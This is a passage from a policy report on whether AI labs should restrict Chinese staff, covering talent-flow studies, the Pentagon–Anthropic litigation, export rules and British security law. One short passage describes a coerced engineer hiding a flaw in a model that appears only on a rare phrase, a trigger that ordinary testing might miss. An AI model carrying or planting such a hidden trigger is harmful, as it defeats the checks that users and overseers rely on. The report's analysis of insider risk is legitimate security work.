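Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, traced the 100 China-educated authors in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. About 2 per cent left each year, during a period that included a trade war, a pandemic and the China Initiative. Because the sample had only 100 people, the true proportion who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 per cent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had earlier found that 91 per cent of Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

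Chinese researchers who have not yet moved abroad, however, are increasingly staying at home, and China now employs more top AI researchers than the United States, according to a Carnegie China study summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The study's figures for 2022 differ slightly from MacroPolo's, so years are comparable only within each count.

| Count | Year | Top researchers working in the US | Top researchers working in China |
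|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Carnegie China | 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* says that the UK accounts for only a small share of the world's AI researchers. MacroPolo found that Britain became slightly more important as a destination between 2019 and 2022, but Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Oxford has since dropped out of the top institutions. City AM also cites a count by The Economist in which half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China. A British lab that ruled out Chinese applicants would therefore give up a large part of the researchers it could recruit.

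### Fear, departures and lost work

No study has measured what happens when an AI lab starts treating its Chinese staff as suspects. The closest evidence comes from research by several teams on how the China Initiative and worsening US-China relations affected universities.

*Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Xie, Lin and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI, which studies China's economy, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

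An earlier version of the paper, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), acknowledged that the respondents were a convenience sample and that the results might exaggerate the fear. Frightened scientists have more reason to answer such a survey. A 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li is better evidence on this point because it also included non-Chinese scientists. It found that 50.7 per cent of the Chinese scientists had considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 11.7 per cent of the others.

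Xie and colleagues also used a database of more than 200 million papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. They counted 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to China, including Hong Kong, rose from 48 to 67 per cent, so the number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,750. Stanford SCCEI estimates that departures to all countries rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began.

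The timing does not prove that the initiative caused the increase. Xie and colleagues had no comparison group, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. Researchers who consider leaving may also decide to stay. While 61 per cent of Xie's respondents had thought about leaving, only 13 of the 100 AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group left in six years.

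Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, tried to separate the effect of political tension from that of China's growing appeal. They collected the CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019, and used their names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. They compared how this group's choices changed after 2016 with how everyone else's did. Relative to the others, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, a fall of about 15 per cent. Among those from top universities, the fall was 5.7 percentage points.

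These students mostly went to other English-speaking countries, and the share who enrolled in China did not rise. Their chance of choosing a British university rose by 0.9 percentage points, about a tenth of the average for all students. The fall in American enrolment was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, which makes it less relevant to labs in San Francisco.

Flynn and colleagues also followed 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers who were already in the United States. After 2016, these researchers published about 8 per cent fewer papers than similar peers, and 11 per cent fewer in American journals. They were also 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. The decline began two years before the China Initiative and also affected people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding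 more to perceived hostility than to any particular policy.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The first version of the study put the loss of output at up to 6 per cent, as Lim (2024) reported, and the revised version raised that estimate. The data end in 2019 and cover all of science, and inferring ethnicity from names produces some errors. Output is also harder to measure in AI, because a computer scientist who leaves a university for a secretive company may stop publishing while doing more research than before. Flynn and colleagues cite a study by Suzan Sim and A-Sung Hong which found that tension between the two countries made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. Employees who fear losing a job, and perhaps a visa with it, may well work longer hours.

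Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, examined the period after the NIH began its inquiry into foreign ties. They studied 113,226 life scientists in the United States, whether or not the agency funded them. Of these, 35,140 had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and the rest had worked only with people in other foreign countries. Everyone's recent papers had fewer citations, since there had been less time to cite them, so what matters is the difference between the two falls. On a logarithmic scale, citations fell by 0.96 for those with Chinese collaborators and by 0.87 for the others:

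−0.96 − (−0.87) = −0.09

The gap of 0.09 means that the first group lost roughly 9 per cent more. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier output, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at about 10 per cent of citations but only 2 per cent of papers in the main medical database. They could not tell whether the work had become worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite it. Pandemic restrictions in China may also have contributed, although the decline started in 2019. The study covers scientists who collaborated with China, most of whom were not Asian, so it measures the harm from broken partnerships better than the harm from ethnic suspicion.

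Together, the studies make it likely that suspicion harms far more people than the investigators contacted. But they are a poor basis for estimating the harm at an AI lab, where pay is much higher and staff do not apply for federal grants.

### What a researcher takes with her

Opponents of exclusion argue that it would strengthen the rival it is meant to hold back. The classic example is the US government's treatment of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called it the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. In 1950 the government accused Qian of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. It kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China, where he led missile development.

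China had very few rocket engineers in 1955 but now has tens of thousands of AI researchers, so one more matters less. But individuals can still make a large difference. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded the Beijing company Moonshot AI in 2023. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). American suspicion does not seem to have driven Yang out. His former supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted never trying to start a company.

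The trade-off for a lab depends on how many of the people it excludes go to Chinese competitors. In the earlier example of a lab with 200 Chinese nationals, excluding them prevented two expected leaks. If a quarter of them then took jobs at Chinese companies, 50 people would bring what they remembered of the lab's methods:

50 ÷ 2 = 25

On these invented numbers, exclusion keeps more knowledge from China only if the average leaker would have passed on over 25 times as much as the average returnee brings. If only one in twenty went back to China, the figure would be five. A leaker might well exceed either figure, because he can copy files, answer specific questions and report on new work for years. A returnee's knowledge of the lab becomes outdated, but her skill does not, and the Chinese company also gets her labour. Nobody knows how many would go back. The 10 per cent in Sheehan and Zhuang's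 sample is a poor guide, because the people in it were mostly free to carry on working.

Excluding Chinese researchers is riskier after a lab has hired them than before. A new graduate the lab declines to hire takes general skill to a competitor but none of the lab's secrets, while an engineer it dismisses after three years knows which training methods worked and which failed. Her confidentiality agreement still binds her, but an American company would struggle to enforce it in Beijing. Moving her to less sensitive work would be safer than dismissing her, if she stays.

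If the engineer from Hangzhou did go back, the Chinese state could also compel her far more easily, because officers in Beijing could summon her and question her for days about her old employer. A lab that excluded her to protect its secrets could therefore make them easier for the Chinese state to obtain.

Supporters of exclusion can reasonably argue that, over the longer term, if fewer Chinese researchers train in America, fewer can carry its methods home. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a Singapore scholar, says of growing restrictions on movement that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". American labs want to keep this tacit knowledge of how to train models.

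The evidence on whether such separation hurts China is mixed. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the American investigations grew more slowly in both countries, and the link was somewhat stronger for China. But Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among researchers in China who had relied heavily on American science.

Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, argues that the United States has gained from decades of openness because it attracts and keeps high performers. The stay rates support this. But a lab cannot use them to decide how many people should have access to its most valuable secrets, because a country can welcome researchers whom a company keeps away from model weights.

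### Would China get them anyway?

China increasingly trains and employs its own experts. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford which found that China now produces leading researchers who have never studied or worked abroad, and is also winning back people who spent years in America. Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going home. If they would leave anyway, American labs would lose less by excluding them than critics of exclusion claim.

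However, better jobs in China could also make researchers more sensitive to how American employers treat them. Fifteen years ago, a scientist who felt unwelcome in California might have stayed because no Chinese employer offered comparable work, but several now do. Flynn and colleagues' results fit this, since students from top universities, who had the most choice, turned away from America at the highest rate. Most of those who had already settled in America stayed, at least until 2025, so any further loss caused by exclusion could most easily come from this group.

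The Chinese government wants Chinese researchers abroad to return. It recruits through programmes such as Qiming, and President Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035, according to Just Security. China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Pushing out Chinese researchers would therefore make available the people China is best placed to hire.

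### Could the labs do without them?

American labs could try to recruit more people from elsewhere. If every China-educated researcher in the 2022 sample had left, American institutions would have needed about 61 per cent more people from all other backgrounds to replace them (38 ÷ 62 ≈ 0.61). That would be difficult, because almost half of the world's top researchers that year had studied in China. India was the obvious alternative, but MacroPolo found that a fifth of top Indian AI researchers were staying at home in 2022, compared with almost none in 2019.

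A single leading lab could replace Chinese researchers more easily than the country could. It needs at most a few thousand researchers and can outbid universities and smaller companies for them. Much of the loss would then fall on those employers, and the country would still have fewer experts. Exclusion might therefore do a lab little harm even if it were a bad policy for the United States.

Labs may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of their coding and experiments, so losing researchers might matter less. This argument applies more to routine engineering than to choosing what to investigate, and it weakens the case for keeping a large staff more than the case for keeping the best researchers. But if a small team directs work that once took hundreds of people, each member can reach more of the lab's secrets, and a foreign state has more reason to pressure each one. Before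 automation reaches that point, dismissed employees could take their knowledge to competitors who are also trying to automate research.

### Would faster citizenship help?

In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a former US national security official who works at OpenAI, called for a faster path to citizenship for foreign researchers, which would tie them more closely to the United States instead of shutting them out. US law currently limits each country's share of employment-based permanent residence, so applicants born in China often wait years before the five-year qualifying period for citizenship begins.

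Citizenship would remove some of Beijing's leverage over the engineer, since she would no longer depend on a Chinese consulate for her passport. A colleague on a work visa would gain more from it, because losing his job would no longer threaten his right to stay, and foreign-person rules such as the June 2026 order would not cover him. He might then be more willing to report an approach.

Her parents would still be in Hangzhou, however, and an American passport did not protect Victor and Cynthia Liu from an exit ban. But as a citizen she could sponsor her parents for permanent residence without waiting in the annual queue, which no other legal status, including a green card, would let her do. If they moved to California, state security would lose its most obvious means of pressure. They might not want to leave, though, and Chinese officials could refuse them passports.

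Faster naturalisation would do little to stop people who spy willingly. Ping Li, Xiaoqing Zheng and Chenguang Gong were all American citizens born in China, and a shorter wait for citizenship would give officials less time to notice someone like them. Citizenship would not end suspicion at work either, since the drop in output that Flynn and colleagues measured also occurred among people who were probably American from birth.

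## What have governments done about foreign staff at AI labs?

The US government has mostly dealt with foreign staff at AI labs through laws and regulations written for other purposes, such as a procurement law against sabotage and export controls on technology. Britain has a severe law against helping foreign states but largely leaves labs to vet their own staff.

### The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic

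The most direct official claim that a lab's Chinese employees are a danger came up in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to let it use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

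Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with the company, signed a declaration defending the decision. He said, among other things, that Anthropic's Chinese staff raised the risk to the military if they were to comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He also said that leaders of other labs had given adequate assurances.

Michael worries about sabotage, which is a different risk from theft. The engineer from Hangzhou might copy a training method for Chinese officials, but they could also tell her to hide a flaw in a model meant for the American military. Ordinary testing might well miss a flaw that appeared only in response to a rare phrase.

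Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, answered in his own sworn declaration. According to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*, he said that Anthropic personnel go through the government vetting required for access to classified information. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had built the models meant for classified systems.

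This answers part of Michael's claim, because clearances normally require American citizenship and a team of cleared staff would therefore not include Chinese nationals. But Anthropic recruits internationally, so not all of its staff can be cleared. If the cleared team started from a model that uncleared colleagues had trained, the team's clearances would not protect the earlier work.

### Does the argument single out Anthropic?

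The National Intelligence Law applies to a Chinese citizen at Google or OpenAI exactly as it does to one at Anthropic. The risk of sabotage under compulsion at any lab can be written as:

expected incidents = number of Chinese staff who can alter a model × chance that China compels one × chance that the lab misses it

Suppose two labs each have 50 such people, and China has a 1 in 1,000 chance of compelling each of them. If the first lab would miss one case in five and the second would miss two in five, the expected numbers are:

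50 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.01, and 50 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.02

The second lab is twice as risky only because its safeguards are worse. An assurance from its chief executive would reduce the risk if it led to better code review or tighter access, but it would not reduce the pressure on an engineer whose parents state security had just visited. Michael's distinction therefore depends on how far the Pentagon trusted each lab's management. A customer can reasonably consider that, but it has little to do with Chinese law.

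The Pentagon also had some evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were good, because its counterintelligence and security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This clearance allows a company to do classified work. It does not clear each employee, but the process includes a review of foreign influence over the company.

The timing counts against the argument too. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement on weapons and surveillance. An agreement on those subjects would not have changed who worked at Anthropic, so it is hard to see how the two sides could have been so close if Chinese staff had been a serious obstacle. Other leading labs also employ Chinese nationals, but Anthropic was still the only American company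 with the designation in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand.

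Judge Lin's 59-page order never addresses foreign staff. She traced the government's reasons to a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, which by her account concerned hidden flaws, control of the software and the company's conduct in the negotiations. By the summer, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. In her view, that left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. She did not have to decide whether Chinese employees make a supplier dangerous, but an argument based on Chinese staff would have had the same weakness as the one about opaque technology, because neither is unique to Anthropic.

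She found that once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. She also found that the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it. An employee coerced into acting for China would therefore have to plant a flaw before delivery. The government, which was claiming a risk, offered no evidence that the testing would miss such a flaw, though that doesn't prove the tests would catch it.

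The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that the department had considered any. For a risk from foreign staff, an obvious alternative would be to let only cleared employees work on the Pentagon's models, and Ramasamy said Anthropic already did roughly that.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. His summary of the reasons includes the limits Anthropic builds into the model, occasions when those limits stopped government users from completing tasks, and an argument over Claude's use in an operation abroad, but not the nationality of Anthropic's staff. Judge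 Karen Henderson dissented.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Next stage | Government's earlier appeal still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The government had appealed against Judge Lin's preliminary order in April, and the appeal court for the western states paused that case until the Washington court ruled. The request for a rehearing in Washington was still undecided in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because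 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The second row of the table could matter to foreign staff at every lab. Judge Lin read "adversary" to exclude a supplier that merely argues with its customer. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or extract data from it, which plainly includes an engineer acting under threat. If the ruling stands, a future defence secretary could try to exclude a lab because of its Chinese employees. The secretary would still have to show that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. But the Washington judges gave the Pentagon considerable latitude. When they refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. A lab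 that wants defence contracts might decide to keep Chinese nationals off some projects without being asked.

### How the deemed-export rule works

Export controls affect the daily work of foreign staff more directly. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can export technology by showing it to a foreign employee in California.

The "deemed export" rule applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country. A conversation at a whiteboard or a look at a screen can count as a release.

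To find out whether it needs a licence, a lab first checks whether the colleague is a foreign person. The engineer is not, because she is a permanent resident, so the lab can stop there. A Chinese colleague on an H-1B visa is a foreign person, so the lab has to go on to the other questions.

The lab then checks whether the information is controlled. The controls don't cover published information or fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. University groups can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, but a company that keeps its training methods secret usually can't.

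If neither exclusion applies, the lab checks the information against the Commerce Control List, which sorts technology by type and by the reason for controlling it. For each reason, a chart shows the countries for which a licence is needed. Much commercial technology is not on the list and needs no licence for most destinations. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to the list in January 2025, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

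Finally, the lab identifies the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which is the one that counts under the Commerce rules. Someone who grew up in Hangzhou and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Hangzhou.

If the chart requires a licence, the lab looks for an exception. Just Security notes that exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but that nothing comparable exists for Chinese nationals. If no exception applies, the lab must seek a licence for each person and attach a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The lab has to keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. They can add conditions to the licence, such as a technology control plan.

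The State Department runs a separate set of rules for military technology and has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. A lab may not know beforehand which rules will apply to a model's answer.

An American company that sponsors someone for an H-1B visa has to consider these questions early, because it must certify on the petition whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with that person. It makes no such certification about the engineer, who needs no sponsor.

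The rule was designed to stop technology from reaching a country, whether the employee passes it on willingly or under threat, so it takes little account of the leverage a state may have over that employee. It protects against compulsion mainly because people cannot be forced to reveal secrets they never received.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this system to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence to export either model to any country, or to release either to a foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States.

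The department can impose a requirement like this on one company by letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It used such a letter in August 2022 to restrict the chip designer Nvidia's sales to China. A letter can take effect on arrival. Wilful breaches of the export rules carry up to 20 years in prison, so a company that is unsure whether it complies has good reason to stop before negotiating.

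Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. It therefore suspended both models worldwide, Just Security reports, and also cut off access for its own foreign-person employees. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began to restore access.

The letter was poorly targeted as a defence against compulsion by China. It treated British and Canadian researchers the same as Chinese ones, and it did not cover permanent residents such as the engineer. Excluded employees, such as a Chinese colleague on a work visa, lost access to the finished models for 18 days but kept what they knew about how Anthropic had trained them, which might be the knowledge a rival developer would find most useful.

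The letter makes more sense as an attempt to control what anyone could do with the models. Even for that purpose, it might not have been useful for long. A commentary in Lawfare that month called it somewhat likely that people would have freely available models with similar abilities on their desks within a year or two.

If the controls had lasted, Anthropic would have had to apply for a separate licence for each foreign-person employee. A lab with 400 such employees would have had to file 400 applications, and those employees would have had to stay away from the models while they waited. Officials would probably have approved British staff more readily than Chinese staff, so how long employees waited would have depended on their nationality.

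The settlement covered only those two models, and the department kept the power to send another letter to Anthropic or anyone else. A foreign researcher choosing between a lab in San Francisco and one in London or Toronto now has to consider that a letter could bar her from her own project overnight. Moving to London might not protect her, because the letter covered foreign persons wherever they were.

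### A proposed ban and an offer of help

The letter revived fears of a general ban on foreign employees using frontier models, which officials had considered before the June executive order, according to The Information. Nobody has published a text of the ban, so it is unclear whether permanent residents would have counted as foreign. Under the export-control definition, the ban would again not have applied to the engineer, while a ban on all non-citizens would have barred her along with many people from allied countries over whom Beijing has no hold.

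A week before the letter, Trump had taken a more cooperative approach. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. The forms of help it lists include "assisting with personnel vetting".

A lab could use that help because it can confirm a candidate's degree and call a referee, but it cannot find out whether an intelligence agency has seen her name in intercepted messages, or whether the man who keeps inviting her to conferences works for Chinese state security. The government may know both, and it could also tell a lab that a worrying contact was harmless, which might save an innocent person's job.

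The offer is voluntary, and a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon might hesitate to send it a staff list. Vetting also looks for signs of past trouble, but an employee's parents can be threatened years after the employee passes. An employee who lost access because of secret government advice would struggle to contest the decision. Even so, vetting based on the individual and their access fits the risk much better than the June letter did, because it could take account of the engineer's parents and disregard a Canadian's nationality.

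### Chinese citizens at the national laboratories

The US government faces the same question because it employs and hosts foreign researchers itself. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons while others study subjects such as batteries, proteins and the early universe. In January 2026, senators including Tom Cotton wrote to the department asking it to end Chinese nationals' access to the laboratories.

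In the defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories and production sites, unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. The senators wanted a much broader exclusion. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reported that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in the 2023 financial year. The 8,000 figure is not comparable with the letter's figure of up to 3,200 Chinese nationals, because it covers two countries and includes people who may never have visited a laboratory.

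Supporters of a ban have some evidence that China gained from this access. In 2022 the private intelligence company Strider Technologies identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and later returned to China to support research programmes there. Some later worked on military technology. But Strider described China attracting these scientists with salaries and laboratories. A ban on Chinese nationals would reduce that recruitment, but Strider's list provides little evidence of how often Beijing uses threats.

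The dispute now affects private labs too. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI systems for science using the laboratories' data and supercomputers, and ordered high standards of vetting for outside users. The following month, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A rule that excluded Chinese nationals from the laboratories could therefore limit which of a company's employees may work on a joint project. The restriction would apply only to that partnership, much as in defence contracting, and the company could assign those employees to other work.

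The national laboratories are also a poor guide to how a general ban would work at an AI company. They have on-site counterintelligence officers, checks on visitors from sensitive countries and a decades-old division between open and classified research. The department can close one building to foreigners and leave the next one open. At an AI lab, the same people may write a public paper and work on an unreleased model on the same day.

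### What Congress has considered

Lawmakers have paid more attention to the security of AI companies than to the nationality of their staff. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address workforce risks, including insiders, as well as tampering and theft. It applies to labs through their military contracts, so companies without such contracts are not bound by it.

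The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from foreign theft. The playbook would cover insider threats, and labs could choose whether to follow its advice.

Neither text singles out Chinese nationals, and both allow a lab to examine who can copy weights or alter a model, regardless of nationality. In their April 2026 letter, the senators did ask the labs about PRC nationals, but the letter does not require the labs to restrict them.

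### Britain's National Security Act

If the engineer worked in London and complied with Chinese officers, she could face up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023, which made it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power. The Act defines a trade secret as information that specialists in the field do not generally know, that has commercial value and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. A lab's unpublished training method would normally qualify. Prosecutors must also show a link to a foreign power, for example that she acted on its behalf and knew, or ought to have known, that she was doing so.

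Helping a foreign intelligence service with activities in the UK is a separate offence, also with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The Act allows a defence for complying with a legal obligation, but only one that arises under British law, so the engineer could not rely on the National Intelligence Law.

She might plead duress instead. English courts accept that defence only where a person faced a threat of death or serious injury, to herself or someone close to her, and had no reasonable way to escape it. She might have a case if officers hinted at prison and beatings for her father, but not if they threatened his pension. Since officials often begin with milder threats, many compelled employees would have no defence, and might be afraid to go to the police once they had handed over even one document.

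The Act also covers the person making the threat, by making it an offence to use coercion on behalf of a foreign power to interfere with someone's rights in the UK or to prejudice the country's safety or interests. But if the threat comes from an officer in Hangzhou, British police can reach only the engineer.

The 2023 Act refers to a "foreign power", so a prosecutor in the engineer's case would not have to prove that China was an enemy. The Official Secrets Act 1911 required prosecutors to show that the information could help an "enemy". In September 2025 they dropped a case under that Act against two men accused of spying for China, saying the government had not supplied the evidence they needed.

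Britain also started a register of foreign influence in July 2025. Anyone who acts in the UK at the direction of a state on its stricter tier must register or risk up to five years in prison. The government initially placed Russia and Iran on that tier, but not China. Adding China would give prosecutors a simpler charge, but an engineer coerced through fear would be unlikely to register that on a public website.

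### Advice to British companies

Much of the British government's help for technology companies is advice. In October 2023 MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published Secure Innovation, security principles for technology firms. Secure Innovation advises companies to make a board member responsible for security, identify their most valuable assets, check partners and investors, and screen staff according to their role. MI5 said at the time that people it linked to Chinese intelligence had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

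That figure counts approaches, typically from fake recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn, and most people presumably ignored them. It suggests that Chinese intelligence looks for willing contacts on a large scale, which takes few resources and carries little risk. It provides no evidence about threats to relatives.

Small firms probably gain most from the advice. A leading lab already has a security department but lacks information about particular people. British security clearance could supply some of that, but a company cannot obtain it for its own purposes. A government body or an approved contractor must sponsor the employee for a role that needs it, such as the defence work at Babcock and Binary AI. A London lab that wanted clearance-level checks on everyone who could copy its model weights would need the government's agreement.

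### Academic technology approval

The closest British equivalent to a nationality check on researchers is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the Foreign Office runs. Many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, need a certificate before they can study or do research in certain sensitive subjects, such as artificial intelligence. Citizens of the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt.

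The government set the scheme up in 2007 to stop the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It later added advanced conventional military technology, and in 2021 it extended the scheme beyond postgraduate students to include researchers. The Guardian reported in 2023 that officials had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 13 in 2016 and 128 in 2020. The increase is partly due to more people having to apply, so it doesn't show that applicants had become more dangerous.

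Officials look at an applicant's education, employment, publications and funding, so they are well placed to spot someone who has spent years at a Chinese military university. They would probably have little reason to refuse the engineer, since she has no military connection and having elderly parents in Hangzhou is not suspicious in itself. A 2020 US presidential proclamation similarly bars many Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Both systems are designed to catch existing ties to the armed forces.

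The British scheme also covers universities much better than companies. Under the immigration rules, a sponsored worker who does doctoral-level research in a listed subject outside a university may need a certificate, depending on the official code for the job. But someone whose job the Home Office classes as software development may not need one, even if she is designing new ways to train a model. Permanent residents do not need a certificate, so a researcher could pass the check for a doctorate at Oxford, settle in Britain and join a London lab years later without another check.

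### Rules that reach private labs in Britain

Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so employers generally decide which foreign staff can see controlled technology in the office. A company that shows such technology to a Chinese employee in London is not normally exporting it, and needs no licence unless it has reason to think the information will contribute to weapons of mass destruction abroad. It does need a licence if the employee emails controlled files to Beijing or takes them there on a laptop.

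American law partly fills the gap. US rules still apply to controlled American technology after it leaves the country, and showing it to a third-country national abroad can count as a "deemed re-export". Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If it received controlled technology from California, it might need the US government's permission before showing it to a Chinese employee in London, even though the British government would not require permission.

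Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers of large enough stakes in firms in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the UK government, which can block the deal. The government can also stop the transfer of an asset such as a patent or a software licence. It first used the Act to block a transaction in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Ministers can therefore stop a Chinese company from buying a lab's methods, but the Act doesn't let them stop the lab from hiring a Chinese engineer who will learn the same methods at work.

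## Can labs guard against a coerced employee without excluding by nationality?

According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors before its November 2026 stock market listing that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. A background check at hiring cannot detect pressure that has not started. The engineer from Hangzhou could answer every question truthfully when she joins and still get her father's phone call three years later.

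A lab has more control over what happens after the call. It can limit what she can hand over, watch for unusual use of its systems, and make it safer for her to tell someone. The lab can do most of this without knowing her nationality, though some measures depend on knowing where her family lives.

### How a technology control plan works

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to decide which staff may access controlled technology, and under what safeguards. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

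A lab would start by listing what needs protection, such as model weights, unreleased models and training code, and which jobs require access to each item. Most employees would never need access to any of them. The lab would screen the people who do, train them in the rules, and put the items behind separate locks and log-ins. It would then check regularly that nobody had kept their access after changing teams.

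An aerospace company's logs show who opened which drawing. An AI lab needs to log more than file access, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. Just Security advises labs to log employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers. The log would record any questions officers gave the engineer to put to an unreleased model, but not an interview in Hangzhou about what she remembered.

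A plan written only to comply with the deemed-export rule would not cover her, because she is a permanent resident, and it would not cover American citizens either. To guard against coercion, a lab would have to cover everyone with the same access, which goes further than export law requires.

### Vetting by access

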